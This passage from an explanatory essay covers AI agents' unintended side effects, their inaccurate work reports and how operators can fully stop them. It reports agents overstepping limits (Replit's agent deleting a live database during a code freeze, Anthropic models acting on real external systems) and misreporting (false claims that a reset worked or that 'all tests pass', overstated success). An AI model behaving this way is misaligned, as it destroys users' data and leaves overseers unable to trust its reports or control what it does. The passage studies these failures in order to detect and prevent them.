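They also found that a do-nothing baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as an impact. The agent can collect the reward and then remove the impact by putting the vase back on the belt. One fix is to reset the baseline at every step, so that the comparison is with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

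Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), makes the comparison in this way. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises each action for changing how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Q*ᵢ is the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it pursued that goal from then on. The agent's reward falls by the scaled penalty times *λ*, a weight the designer chooses. Suppose an agent could score 10 on a goal that requires a database and 6 on one that doesn't. If deleting the database would reduce only the first score, to 2, the penalty for deleting it is |2 − 10| + |6 − 6| = 8.

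Because the formula uses absolute values, it also penalises gains. It may penalise an agent for obtaining a token for deleting servers, since the agent can then do more than before. Relative reachability counts only lost options, so it would not penalise the agent for gaining the token.

These measures work poorly for processes that keep running. Once the agent has started a monitoring loop, "doing nothing" includes leaving the loop on, so the stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to stop it. Stopping it could even incur a penalty, because that would be a change from doing nothing. The penalty therefore has to discourage the agent from starting the loop.

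The measures also don't describe the effect. The penalty of 8, for example, doesn't identify the database. An agent could learn to avoid such penalties and still be unable to list for a user what it had changed. The penalty also depends on the agent's estimates of what its actions do. If an agent wrongly expects a deletion to affect only a test copy, it will underestimate the harm.

### The email that stayed on the server

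An agent can believe that a change happened when it didn't. In the first case study of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent the researcher didn't own, and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, but not what it was, the researcher asked it to delete the email.

Ash had no tool for deleting emails, because nobody had finished setting one up. It looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved the reset, and confirmed it when Ash double-checked. Ash then said the reset was complete.

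Ash had reset only the email setup on its own machine. The message was still on the servers of the email provider, Proton, where Ash's owner saw it. In their discussion, Shapira and colleagues say that Ash blew up its mail server, but their account of the events shows that the provider's mailbox was unaffected. The reset didn't make the change the researcher wanted, and it had an effect the owner didn't want, since Ash could no longer use its email until the owner reinstalled the software by hand.

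The reset also removed Ash's usual way of finding out that it was wrong. The next day, when the owner asked for a summary of the previous day, Ash published a post with the line "Nuclear options work" on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting the password, so the false claim had reached an agent with no access to the mailbox.

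Ash had changed one copy and described the result as if there were no others, as it did when it removed the researchers' names from its files.

### Building on a step that may have failed

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the company Cyware, was trying out Google's Gemini CLI. Gupta asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Readers discussed Gupta's account of what followed on the forum Hacker News, and the site frontpage carries a copy of the thread. The passages they quote give this sequence:

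1. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and decided to try something else.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command for creating a folder, to make "anuraag_xyz project" beside the current folder.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move everything there, and treated the move as successful. On Windows, the asterisk covers files but not sub-folders.
4. It found the sub-folders still in place and tried to move them separately.
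5. It then couldn't find the files. It concluded that `mkdir` had probably failed silently and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location".

According to Gupta, the new folder never existed, so Windows treated its name as a new file name. Each file took that name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this explanation. But Gupta also wrote that AI helped with the analysis, and admitted knowing almost nothing about how the Windows command works.

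Several commenters dispute the explanation. One writes that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name and stops with an error, so the files should have stayed where they were. Another says that the command creates the missing folder, so the files should have been safe inside it. A third points out that the folder listings in the session show no file with the name that all the others were supposedly given. These objections contradict one another as well as Gupta, and none explains why the files were missing. Running the same commands on the same version of Windows would at least show how `move` behaves.

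If the files did end up in a new adjacent folder, the agent's false belief was its last one, when it told Gupta, "I have lost your data." But Gupta reported the files lost, and he would presumably have found them if they had been there.

On any of these accounts, the agent went on issuing commands without finding out what the earlier ones had done. A command normally returns a status number, with zero for success, so the agent could have checked the status of `mkdir` before moving anything. Looking inside the new folder would have been harder, since the agent said its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder. That means it had tried to send the files to a place it couldn't inspect. It could have created the new folder inside the project, or asked Gupta to confirm that the folder existed.

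The overwriting that Gupta suspected does happen elsewhere. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user's bug report on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that had to rename hundreds of photographs. It wrote a loop using a feature of the bash shell but ran it in zsh, where the feature returned nothing. The loop therefore gave every file the same name, and each photograph overwrote the one before it until only one of about 883 was left. Checking the status of each command would probably not have helped, because each rename ran as written. Counting the files before and after, or trying the loop on two photographs first, would have exposed the error.

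### A deletion wrongly called irreversible

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On July 18, 2025, he posted that the agent had deleted the application's entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore databases.

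That was wrong. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants* quotes Lemkin's later post that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but the data survived in both accounts. According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the company had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project.

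The agent was right about the deletion but wrong about whether anyone could undo it. That depends on what copies the company keeps, which neither the deletion command nor the database would show. Lemkin thought the agent might have invented its answer or might not have known about the recovery options.

Replit's repairs suggest that missing information was at least part of the problem. SaaStr reports that the agent must now consult Replit's internal documentation, so it can suggest a rollback when one would help. Replit also separated the development database from the live one, which would have kept the agent's experiments away from Lemkin's data.

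According to Replit's current guide to data recovery, users can restore the development database along with the code by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Scheduled backups come only with certain paid plans, and people with read-only access to a shared application can't restore anything. An agent would need to know the user's plan and access rights, as well as the documentation, before it could say whether a deletion was permanent.

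Either mistake about reversibility can cause harm. An agent that wrongly thinks it can undo a deletion may delete too freely. If an agent wrongly tells the user that deleted data is gone for good, the user may spend days rebuilding it or let the recovery period run out. An agent that doesn't know could say so and direct the user to the company's support staff, who can check.

### Real systems taken for something else

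PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test copy. Fortune (2026) describes a similar case, in which a setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation with wrong information about what was real and what was safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it erased the live system of a developer named Grigorev, who later restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud division. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent both propose and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. The same agent might not have caught the error by reviewing the plan again, since it would have relied on the same faulty information.

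In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models took harmful actions on real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim that the models had believed their targets were simulated, and now attributes their statements largely to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. One model, however, had recognised that its target was a real company.

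### Checking the files an agent should have left alone

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change the wrong files, which single incidents don't show. It has 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. Each task gives the agent a fresh set of files, including 15 to 20 distractors, such as last year's version of the spreadsheet that the agent has to edit.

Each task's scoring rules inspect one or more files, called target files. The agent passes if those files are correct at the end, for example with the right value in a particular cell. It preserves its surroundings if every other file that existed at the start still exists and is byte-for-byte identical. The main score requires both.

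In one task, a secretary at an engineering office asked the agent to mark a building case as expired in this year's register of deadlines. The agent first wrote "expired" in the 2025 register, which was the wrong one, then found the current register and wrote it there too. It passed the task but failed on preservation because it had also changed the 2025 register. It could have truthfully reported that the case was now marked as expired in the right register without mentioning the other change.

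The table gives the results for five of the nine models. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Passed the task | Preserved other files | Did both | Passed tasks with another file changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 82.5% | 49.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 81.3% | 48.8% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 73.9% | 38.6% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 58.7% | 24.1% | 41% |
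| EuroLLM 9B | 21.5% | 50.2% | 10.8% | 50% |

The better models did better on both measures, but for any one model, passing a task was almost unrelated to preserving the other files. If the two were independent, Gemini would have done both in 0.593 × 0.825, or 48.9 percent, of tasks. It did both in 49.2 percent. The same calculation comes within about one and a half points of the actual figure for all nine models. A user who sees that a task succeeded therefore learns almost nothing about whether the agent damaged something else. The same was true of unauthorized actions in AuthorizationBench.

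Ranaldi and colleagues also read 400 failed runs. In about a quarter, the agent edited a file whose name resembled the target's. In another 18 percent, it used a general shell command where a dedicated tool existed. A shell command such as a wildcard deletion could affect several files at once.

These models are well behind the current ones, and each attempted each task only once, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates of today's rates. The byte-for-byte rule can also fail an agent that wrote in the wrong register and then corrected its mistake, because some programs change a spreadsheet's bytes just by saving it. The rule can miss damage too. If the scoring rules check only one cell of a target spreadsheet, the agent could spoil the rest of the sheet without losing a point.

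The researchers used the state of the files before the task as their baseline. This works in a sandbox, where nobody else is editing the files, so they would have stayed the same if the agent had done nothing. In a shared office folder, a colleague's edits during the task would be counted as the agent's.

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that agents need better state tracking, but their test doesn't show whether the agents knew what they had changed. The agent in Bologna may have noticed its first edit and ignored it, or may never have realized that there were two registers. Researchers could find out by asking each agent at the end which files it had changed, then scoring its answer for completeness and accuracy against the actual changes.

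### Changes that leave no trace on the disk

Comparing files reveals only what happened on the disk being compared. In a French task from the same benchmark, the agent had to email a treasurer about an expense claim. Sending the message created two new files, which the preservation rule didn't cover because it applies only to files that existed at the start. That was fair, because the user had asked for the email. But if the agent had also sent the claim to fifty other people, and the software had stored those messages in the same way, the rule wouldn't have covered those files either.

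When an agent sends an email from a real account, the important change is the copy that arrives on the recipient's server. The main changes from a purchase are an order in the shop's records and a charge in the bank's. Any of these can occur while the files on the agent's computer stay the same, or while the only difference is a receipt in a folder of new files.

For the same reason, restoring the computer from a backup doesn't reverse them. Wiping the record of an order wouldn't cancel the order, just as Ash's reset didn't delete the email. The sender usually can't retrieve an email, and the recipient may have acted on it by then.

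To catch such changes, an evaluator has to compare the records of each outside service before and after the task. This is feasible in a test with imitation shops and mailboxes, which the evaluator controls and can reset. On live services, the evaluator may not be allowed to see the records. Other customers also change them constantly, so the comparison can't separate the agent's changes from theirs unless the service records who made each one.

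## What agents report about their own work

To find out how a task went, users usually read the agent's work report, its written account of what it did and what resulted. Suppose the agent in the demo example ends on Monday with this report: "Monitoring is running and will survive a restart. I have deleted the temporary screenshots."

The report omits the access token and the changed configuration file, which makes it incomplete even if both sentences are true. If the agent never tested a restart, the words "will survive a restart" are an unsupported claim, even if they turn out to be true. If the screenshots are still on the disk, the second sentence is false. It is a lie only if the agent had the correct information and wrote the sentence to mislead the user.

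The user can't tell from the report whether a false statement is a lie. The deletion command may have failed without an error message, the agent may have lost track of the job during compaction, or it may have skipped the job and hidden the fact. As with lost processes, researchers can check the execution log to see whether the model ever received the information, but the model may have received it and overlooked it. A better test is to copy the session just before the agent writes its report and ask the copy whether the screenshots still exist. If the copy answers correctly but the report is wrong, the agent probably knew the truth, though it may have been careless. Researchers could then check whether such errors are more common when a false report would earn the agent a reward.

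Omissions and unsupported claims are easier to study, because finding them requires only a comparison between the report and the log.

### A collection of real coding sessions

Much of the evidence comes from programmers' ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who installed a logging tool from Entire.io and saved the logs in public code repositories. The logs include the user's requests, the agent's messages and its tool calls. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, and about 69 percent of the sessions were from Claude Code.

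These developers chose to publish their sessions, so they are early adopters, and the collection includes no confidential company code. Some of the worst sessions are probably missing, because there may be no saved log if a developer gave up on a session and threw away its output.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 5,785 of these sessions, and 14,789 from another source, for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58 percent of them the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, even as problems overall became less frequent. The figure excludes every false report that the developer believed, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false reports.

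### One action in eleven

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work its report covers. The study used an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions and treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. A language model divided each report into claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the log. In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the average report mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions.

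This number depends heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all 39 files" would count as mentioning one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so even a perfect report of that length couldn't score above 4/59, or about 7 percent.

The researchers also gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, a standard measure that combines the completeness and accuracy defined earlier:

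F1 = 2 × completeness × accuracy ÷ (completeness + accuracy)

The average F1 was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. That may be an overestimate, because if every action on a list is real (an accuracy of 1), an F1 of 0.202 corresponds to a completeness of only 11 percent.

An incomplete report was only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

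Some reports also seemed to describe the agent's plan instead of its work. For 2,327 sessions in which the agent had stated a plan, the researchers calculated how much of the report's sequence of actions fitted the plan, minus how much fitted the log. This difference rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. But some of the pattern is built into the calculation. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so the difference can't be positive. The positive differences in other sessions are better evidence that an agent may report something it planned but never did, like the email alert in the demo example.

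### Which omissions matter

An omission from an agent's report matters if the reader would have done something differently with the missing information. Someone who has to clean up after an agent needs to know about a token, for example, but not about a file search. A summary is supposed to leave most things out, and one that mentioned all 59 actions would be about as long as the log, so the share of actions that a report omits is a poor measure of its quality.

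These standards can give very different results on Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions, or 0.3 percent, matched their pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Reports could mention all of these and still omit more than 99 percent of the actions. Counting how many of the 1,148 the reports did mention would be a better measure of the reports' usefulness than the overall average.

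Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to measuring what a reader needs by testing for facts instead of actions. An agent running the model HY4-preview worked on 37 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, each in four stages: investigating the bug, fixing it, testing the fix and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a model used the full record to pick out facts about the state of the task and write questions about them. The researchers put the same 4,799 questions to models acting as readers, which had different amounts of information, and to a copy of the agent.

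| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| A reader with only the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| A reader with everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| A reader with the full record, including the model's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent, asked directly | 93.6% |

The agent answered without using any tools, so the information was already in its context, and most of these omissions can't be explained by the agent not knowing the facts. But users can get the missing facts only if they know what to ask about. Even for the 30 bugs that the agent fixed, after it had gone through the risk assessment stage, a reader of the reports scored 34.8 points lower than a reader of the full record.

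In one case, an agent tried to compare test results with and without its fix. It put the original files back, but the command crashed before any tests ran, which left the folder without the fix. The agent then restored its changes from a backup and repeated the comparison. It reported the final results but not the failed attempt. Most users didn't need to know about the failure because the agent had repaired the damage, but they would have needed to know if the session had ended before the repair.

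Another omission could have done more harm. While working on Django, a widely used web framework, the agent discovered that its fix might cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. The error could occur when someone changed their password and then visited from another device. The reports never explained this condition, so a developer reading them would have had no reason to test for it.

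A broad category labelled "facts" accounted for 43 percent of the gap between the reports and the full record. Failures accounted for about 17 percent, progress for 16 percent and risks for 5 percent. Two people examined a sample, and each attributed more than half of the gap to things that the reports mentioned in too little detail rather than left out. For example, a report might mention a test without explaining what it covered.

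Some of these details may be trivial, since the questions were generated by a model and could be about something as minor as the exact name of a script. To check, Xu and colleagues had two other raters, both models, judge whether 200 of the questions would matter to a supervisor. The gap was still 36 points on the 125 scored questions that both raters considered relevant.

They then tested whether the missing facts would change a decision. A model acting as the supervisor read the reports and wrote the agent's next instruction. The researchers added either a fact missing from the reports or one that the supervisor could already have learned from them. Adding a missing fact changed the instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than adding a fact already in the reports. But the latter still changed the instruction in about half of cases, so extra text of any kind had a large effect. The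 researchers read seven of the instructions, and only one clearly dealt with the added fact. This is weak evidence that restoring missing facts changes decisions, and it doesn't show whether the decisions would be better. A test with human supervisors and unfinished tasks would be more convincing.

Reports could convey more without getting longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same length, readers' scores rose from 67 to 75 percent on the subset of the data tested.

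### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often agents make claims that the log doesn't support. A language model judged the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. By this method, 35.3 percent of claims lacked support. The researchers then judged 99 of the model's claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. They found support for 36, compared with the model's 66. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was only 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3 percent, though they think the true rate is probably higher because the model was too lenient.

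In one hand-checked case, an agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run them. In another, an agent said it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes, but the log contained only commands for inspecting existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that their data don't show intent.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, relied on people to judge the claims. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than the records support, so some unfaithful claims may be true. To identify the kinds of unfaithful claims, they started from Tang and colleagues' episodes and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, which gave them 339 claims they could classify. The percentages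 below add up to more than 100 because a claim can belong to several categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent said a plugin should start normally, but had tested it only with a stand-in for the real program. It hung when the user tried it. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
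| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the old one. |

In the last example, the agent did check the service, and it was healthy, but the old process was still running and the new version had not started. Agents had also done real work before making many of the other claims. One agent merged the changes a user wanted, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository.

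These shares cover errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. An overstated success may be easier to notice than a wrong explanation, because the user finds out as soon as the program fails. Dealing with one of these problems typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time.

To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each, whether or not anyone had complained. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels.

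The resemblance to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's 35.3 percent is a coincidence, since that figure is a share of claims and this one is a share of reports. A long report has more chances to include an error. Yang and colleagues also caution that their figure isn't an estimate for all the reports in SWE-chat. They took one report per session, which gives too little weight to sessions with many reports, and they didn't count claims they couldn't resolve as unfaithful.

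### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, a checker based on GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report and the record of the session up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and gives a verdict on each, with evidence. They compared it with the same model given only a short request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Short request |
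|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising faithful claims and one for recognising unfaithful ones. Faithful claims were easier to recognise, and the published scores imply that only about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful. On the unfaithful claims alone, FaithDetector's F1 was 88.9 percent. It missed about one in eight of them, and roughly one in eleven of the claims it flagged was actually faithful. For example, it wrongly flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The human labellers had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

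Yang and colleagues took the test reports from the same collection of sessions as the examples they based the categories on, but used different sessions for each. FaithDetector might do worse on private company projects or on agents that do other kinds of work.

A checker of this kind can also be wrong about what is running, even when it reads the log correctly. In the tests described earlier, Claude Code's stop tool falsely confirmed that it had stopped a process, and the log contained that confirmation. A report that the process had stopped would match the log, so catching the error would require checking the system itself.

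### Simulations with the wrong settings

Sometimes a report looks right because the agent has filled in a required form. In the supercomputing test described earlier, each of 16 agents had to simulate a fluid at its own assigned temperature and finish with a line giving the temperature and the pressure. Metere tried several versions of the instructions. In one that described the settings in ordinary prose, 12 agents left out the option that sets the temperature. Their simulations used the default temperature and ran for 4,000 steps instead of 10,000. According to Metere, the agents still labelled their results with their assigned temperatures.

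The number of mislabelled results may be lower, because a table in the paper counts only eight agents that reported any result in that run. The reports had the expected format, and Metere found the errors only by recalculating the results from the simulation logs. In a later run that gave the agents the exact command with short file paths, 15 of the 16 used the right temperature, but only five reported a pressure within 1 percent of the value in their own logs.

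The agents used a small model with 8 billion parameters, so these rates don't apply to the strongest systems. The results don't suggest deceit either, because agents had to report a temperature on the required line and could produce the error simply by copying the assigned value from their instructions. If the form had also required the exact command, the reader could have noticed the missing option.

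### Errors that turn into stories

An agent's software can also feed it an error that it turns into a believable report. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls this "fail-plausible": the system converts an internal error into coherent but false output. Wu studied a personal assistant built on OpenClaw that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, including one that searched the user's notes each night for interesting connections. One night it went wrong in these steps:

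1. Some text that the job had collected from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character interrupted the program while it was writing a request to a language model, so the request was incomplete.
3. The software that received the request rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function sent this message to the same output as the job's data, and the script stored it as though it were a finding from the notes.
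5. Another model call, which was supposed to look for connections among the findings, received the error messages and produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

The report of a crisis was false, but the model didn't have to lie to produce it. The most important fix was a single symbol in the script that sent error messages to an output separate from the data. The model had some chance to notice the problem, since its input contained the words "HTTP Error", but its instructions were to treat that input as findings.

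In one of the four incidents Wu puts in this category, a simple fallback script, rather than a model, produced the plausible but false report. When a model call failed during a weekly review, the script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had succeeded.

The study covers 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026. In each, a failure lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator appeared normal. A person reading the assistant's output eventually noticed about 70 percent of the failures, often because a message seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests and regular audits, which were better at preventing repeat failures than at anticipating new ones.

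The 70 percent figure partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents. The study included only failures that went unnoticed for a while and were later discovered, so it left out problems that the tests caught immediately and failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu also designed and owns the system, and classified the incidents with the help of Claude, which had helped build the system and drafted the paper. No independent raters checked the categories. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, but its percentages may not apply to another assistant or a less attentive owner.

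The 13-hour failure began when an agent, after dealing with an alert, noted in a file called HEARTBEAT.md that the task was complete. OpenClaw reserves that file for instructions about its periodic wake-ups. Once the file contained text, the model answered every message from the user with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. The runtime removes this code before sending a reply, so the user received nothing.

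The 60-day failure was a backup that couldn't write to an external drive, because macOS doesn't give scheduled jobs full access to the disk by default. The tools Wu used to investigate ran under the same restriction, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. An agent could make the same mistake when a user asks what is still running. If it lacks permission to see some processes, it may get an empty list and report that everything has stopped.

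## Why stopping an agent depends on an inventory

A misleadingly empty process list does most harm when someone has just tried to stop an agent, because it gives them a reason to stop looking. The argument for keeping an inventory, a list of an agent's running state, starts from this kind of mistake:

1. Ending an agent's influence means closing everything that can still act for it.
2. Some of these things can outlive the process that started them.
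3. Operators can close things individually only if they know what those things are.
4. A complete stop therefore needs an inventory.

The argument has a gap, because operators might be able to shut everything down at once without an inventory. Most objections are proposals for doing that.

### Stopping the demo agent

Suppose the user in the demo example cancels the demo on Wednesday and wants everything to stop. They end the agent's session and then revoke its token on the hosting company's website. The table covers the case where the sub-agent runs inside the runtime, and the runtime stops the background tasks it is tracking when it exits, as Claude Code does.

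| Item | When the session ends | An hour later, with the token revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring loop | Stops | Running again |
| Second process (the browser) | May survive the loop | Running again, perhaps twice |
| Scheduled job | Still scheduled | Still scheduled |
| Access token | Still valid | No longer valid |
| Open network port | Closes if the runtime stops the program that holds it open | The same |
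| Temporary folder | Still there | Still there |
| Changed configuration file | Still changed | Still changed |
| Sub-agent | Stops | Stopped |

Revoking the token doesn't affect the loop, because requesting the home page doesn't require a token. If the user stops the loop, the scheduled job restarts it. To stop it permanently, the user also has to delete the job, preferably first. That takes one command, but only someone who knows about the job would think to run it.

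The temporary folder and the configuration file can't act for anyone, so the first premise doesn't strictly cover them. But the changed configuration would keep weakening the site's protection after every process had ended. To stop an agent cleanly, the inventory therefore needs to include lasting changes as well as things that can act.

### Actions that happen after a stop

A runtime can also report that an agent has stopped while one of its actions is still in progress. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests ran small programs without a language model and used log entries in place of real actions such as sending an email.

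All six frameworks had at least one set-up in which an action went ahead after the caller was told of the cancellation. In three, an action also went ahead after a reported timeout. The outcome depended on details that an operator wouldn't normally see. For example, three of the frameworks cancelled a tool cleanly if its code could be interrupted, but not if the same tool ran in a separate thread.

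Pauses for approval had a similar weakness. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action before it runs. In all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to stop that other action. When Khan ran unmodified frameworks with real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more natural set of customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise. The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are in everyday use.

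### Can operators stop everything without a list?

Destroying the whole machine requires no list of what is on it. In the demo example, this would stop the loop, the browser and the scheduled job, and close the open port. But the hosting company would still accept the token from anyone with a copy, and other services could still carry out requests they had already received. If the agent had been working on the web server, destroying that machine would also take down the user's site.

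Stopping everything often stops things that should have continued. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The order concerned access to models rather than what an agent leaves behind, but an operator who can't tell one agent's processes from another's faces a similar choice between stopping too much and stopping too little.

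Short-lived credentials expire on their own, so nobody has to find them. If the token in the demo example had lasted an hour instead of ninety days, it would have been useless by Monday evening. But before a token expires, an agent may use it to create another token or start a long-running job. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the job may never check the original token again.

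A stronger objection is that operators could block an agent's actions instead of finding its processes. Khan proposes SoundGate, a program outside the agent framework that must approve every action. Once an operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses any further actions from that run, which should work even if nobody has listed the process requesting them. In Khan's tests, it blocked every violation the frameworks had allowed. This approach works only if every action goes through SoundGate.

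With a gate, operators need a list of every route by which the agent can act, such as its email account or the hosting company's API, so that they can put a gate on each one. They no longer need a list of every process, which can change from minute to minute. The list of routes is probably shorter and more stable, but missing a route is just as serious as missing a process.

### The right order, and what no stop can undo

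Stopping an agent can also trigger a task. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Whoever stops the agent has to disable that task first. The hourly job in the demo example is a harmless version, because it acts only when the loop isn't running. A useful inventory therefore records how the items depend on one another.

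Stopping an agent can't take back an email it has sent or a payment it has completed. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel booking. An agent requests a payment of $200, no reply arrives, and the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the payment provider, or it may have gone through and the reply was lost. Before closing its books, the business needs to know which payments have already happened and whether any more can.

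In their design, a payment service records each payment in a journal before giving it permission to go ahead. To close the books, the service installs a fence, which stops new entries and new permissions. Let *J* be the payments in the journal, *R* those that could still happen and *E* those that have happened. Once the fence is in place, *J* no longer changes, and

*R* ∪ *E* ⊆ *J*

The journal therefore contains every payment that has happened or could still happen. When *R* is empty, no more payments are possible, but the service may still lack confirmation of which payments are in *E*. If the hotel payment goes through but the reply is lost, no more money can move, but the business can't close its books until the provider confirms the payment.

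Nandi and colleagues proved this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and tested their software against a simulated payment provider. The result comes close to a proof of the inventory argument, but only for payments that go through the one service. If the agent pays by another route, perhaps with a second key, the journal won't include the payment or show that it is missing. The journal can be relied on as complete only if the agent is forced to make every payment through the service.

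### Root-scoped quiescence

Most agents act through several services, each with its own records. Zhu and Wang propose a way to stop an agent across all of them, which they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the original grant of permission from which the agent's other permissions derive. Quiescence means nothing can take new action under that grant.

A remote worker program with permission from two separate roots, A and B, illustrates the problem. Work under A has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit. All of these steps succeed, but the worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Killing the worker would prevent this, but it would also stop legitimate work under B.

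Their protocol has six steps, which cover four main tasks:

1. Freeze new grants. A central ledger marks the root's current permission as retired, after which nobody can issue, delegate or extend authority under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to cover and the messages already sent between them.
2. Block old authority where it is used. Each service installs its own fence, which rejects any further action that relies on the retired permission. This takes time, so some actions may get through after the freeze. Each of those needs a receipt proving that the service accepted it before its fence went up.
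3. Track outstanding obligations. Every task, credential, timer or queued message that relies on the retired permission must end, lose its ability to act or have a receipt. Alternatively, it can switch to another permission that is sufficient without the retired one. The shared worker could continue in this way under B.
4. Certify. Each service signs a statement of its own position, and a verifier combines the statements into a verdict.

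The tracking includes messages because two services can each correctly report that they have nothing pending while a message is in transit between them. Each message therefore has a unique identifier. If *T* is the set of messages sent under the old permission before the freeze, *O* the set that senders report and *B* the set that recipients account for, the verifier requires *O* = *T* = *B*. Comparing totals isn't enough because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

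The verdict is "quiescent" if every check passes, "not quiescent" if the verifier has identified something that can still act, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. An indeterminate verdict never changes to "quiescent" just because time has passed.

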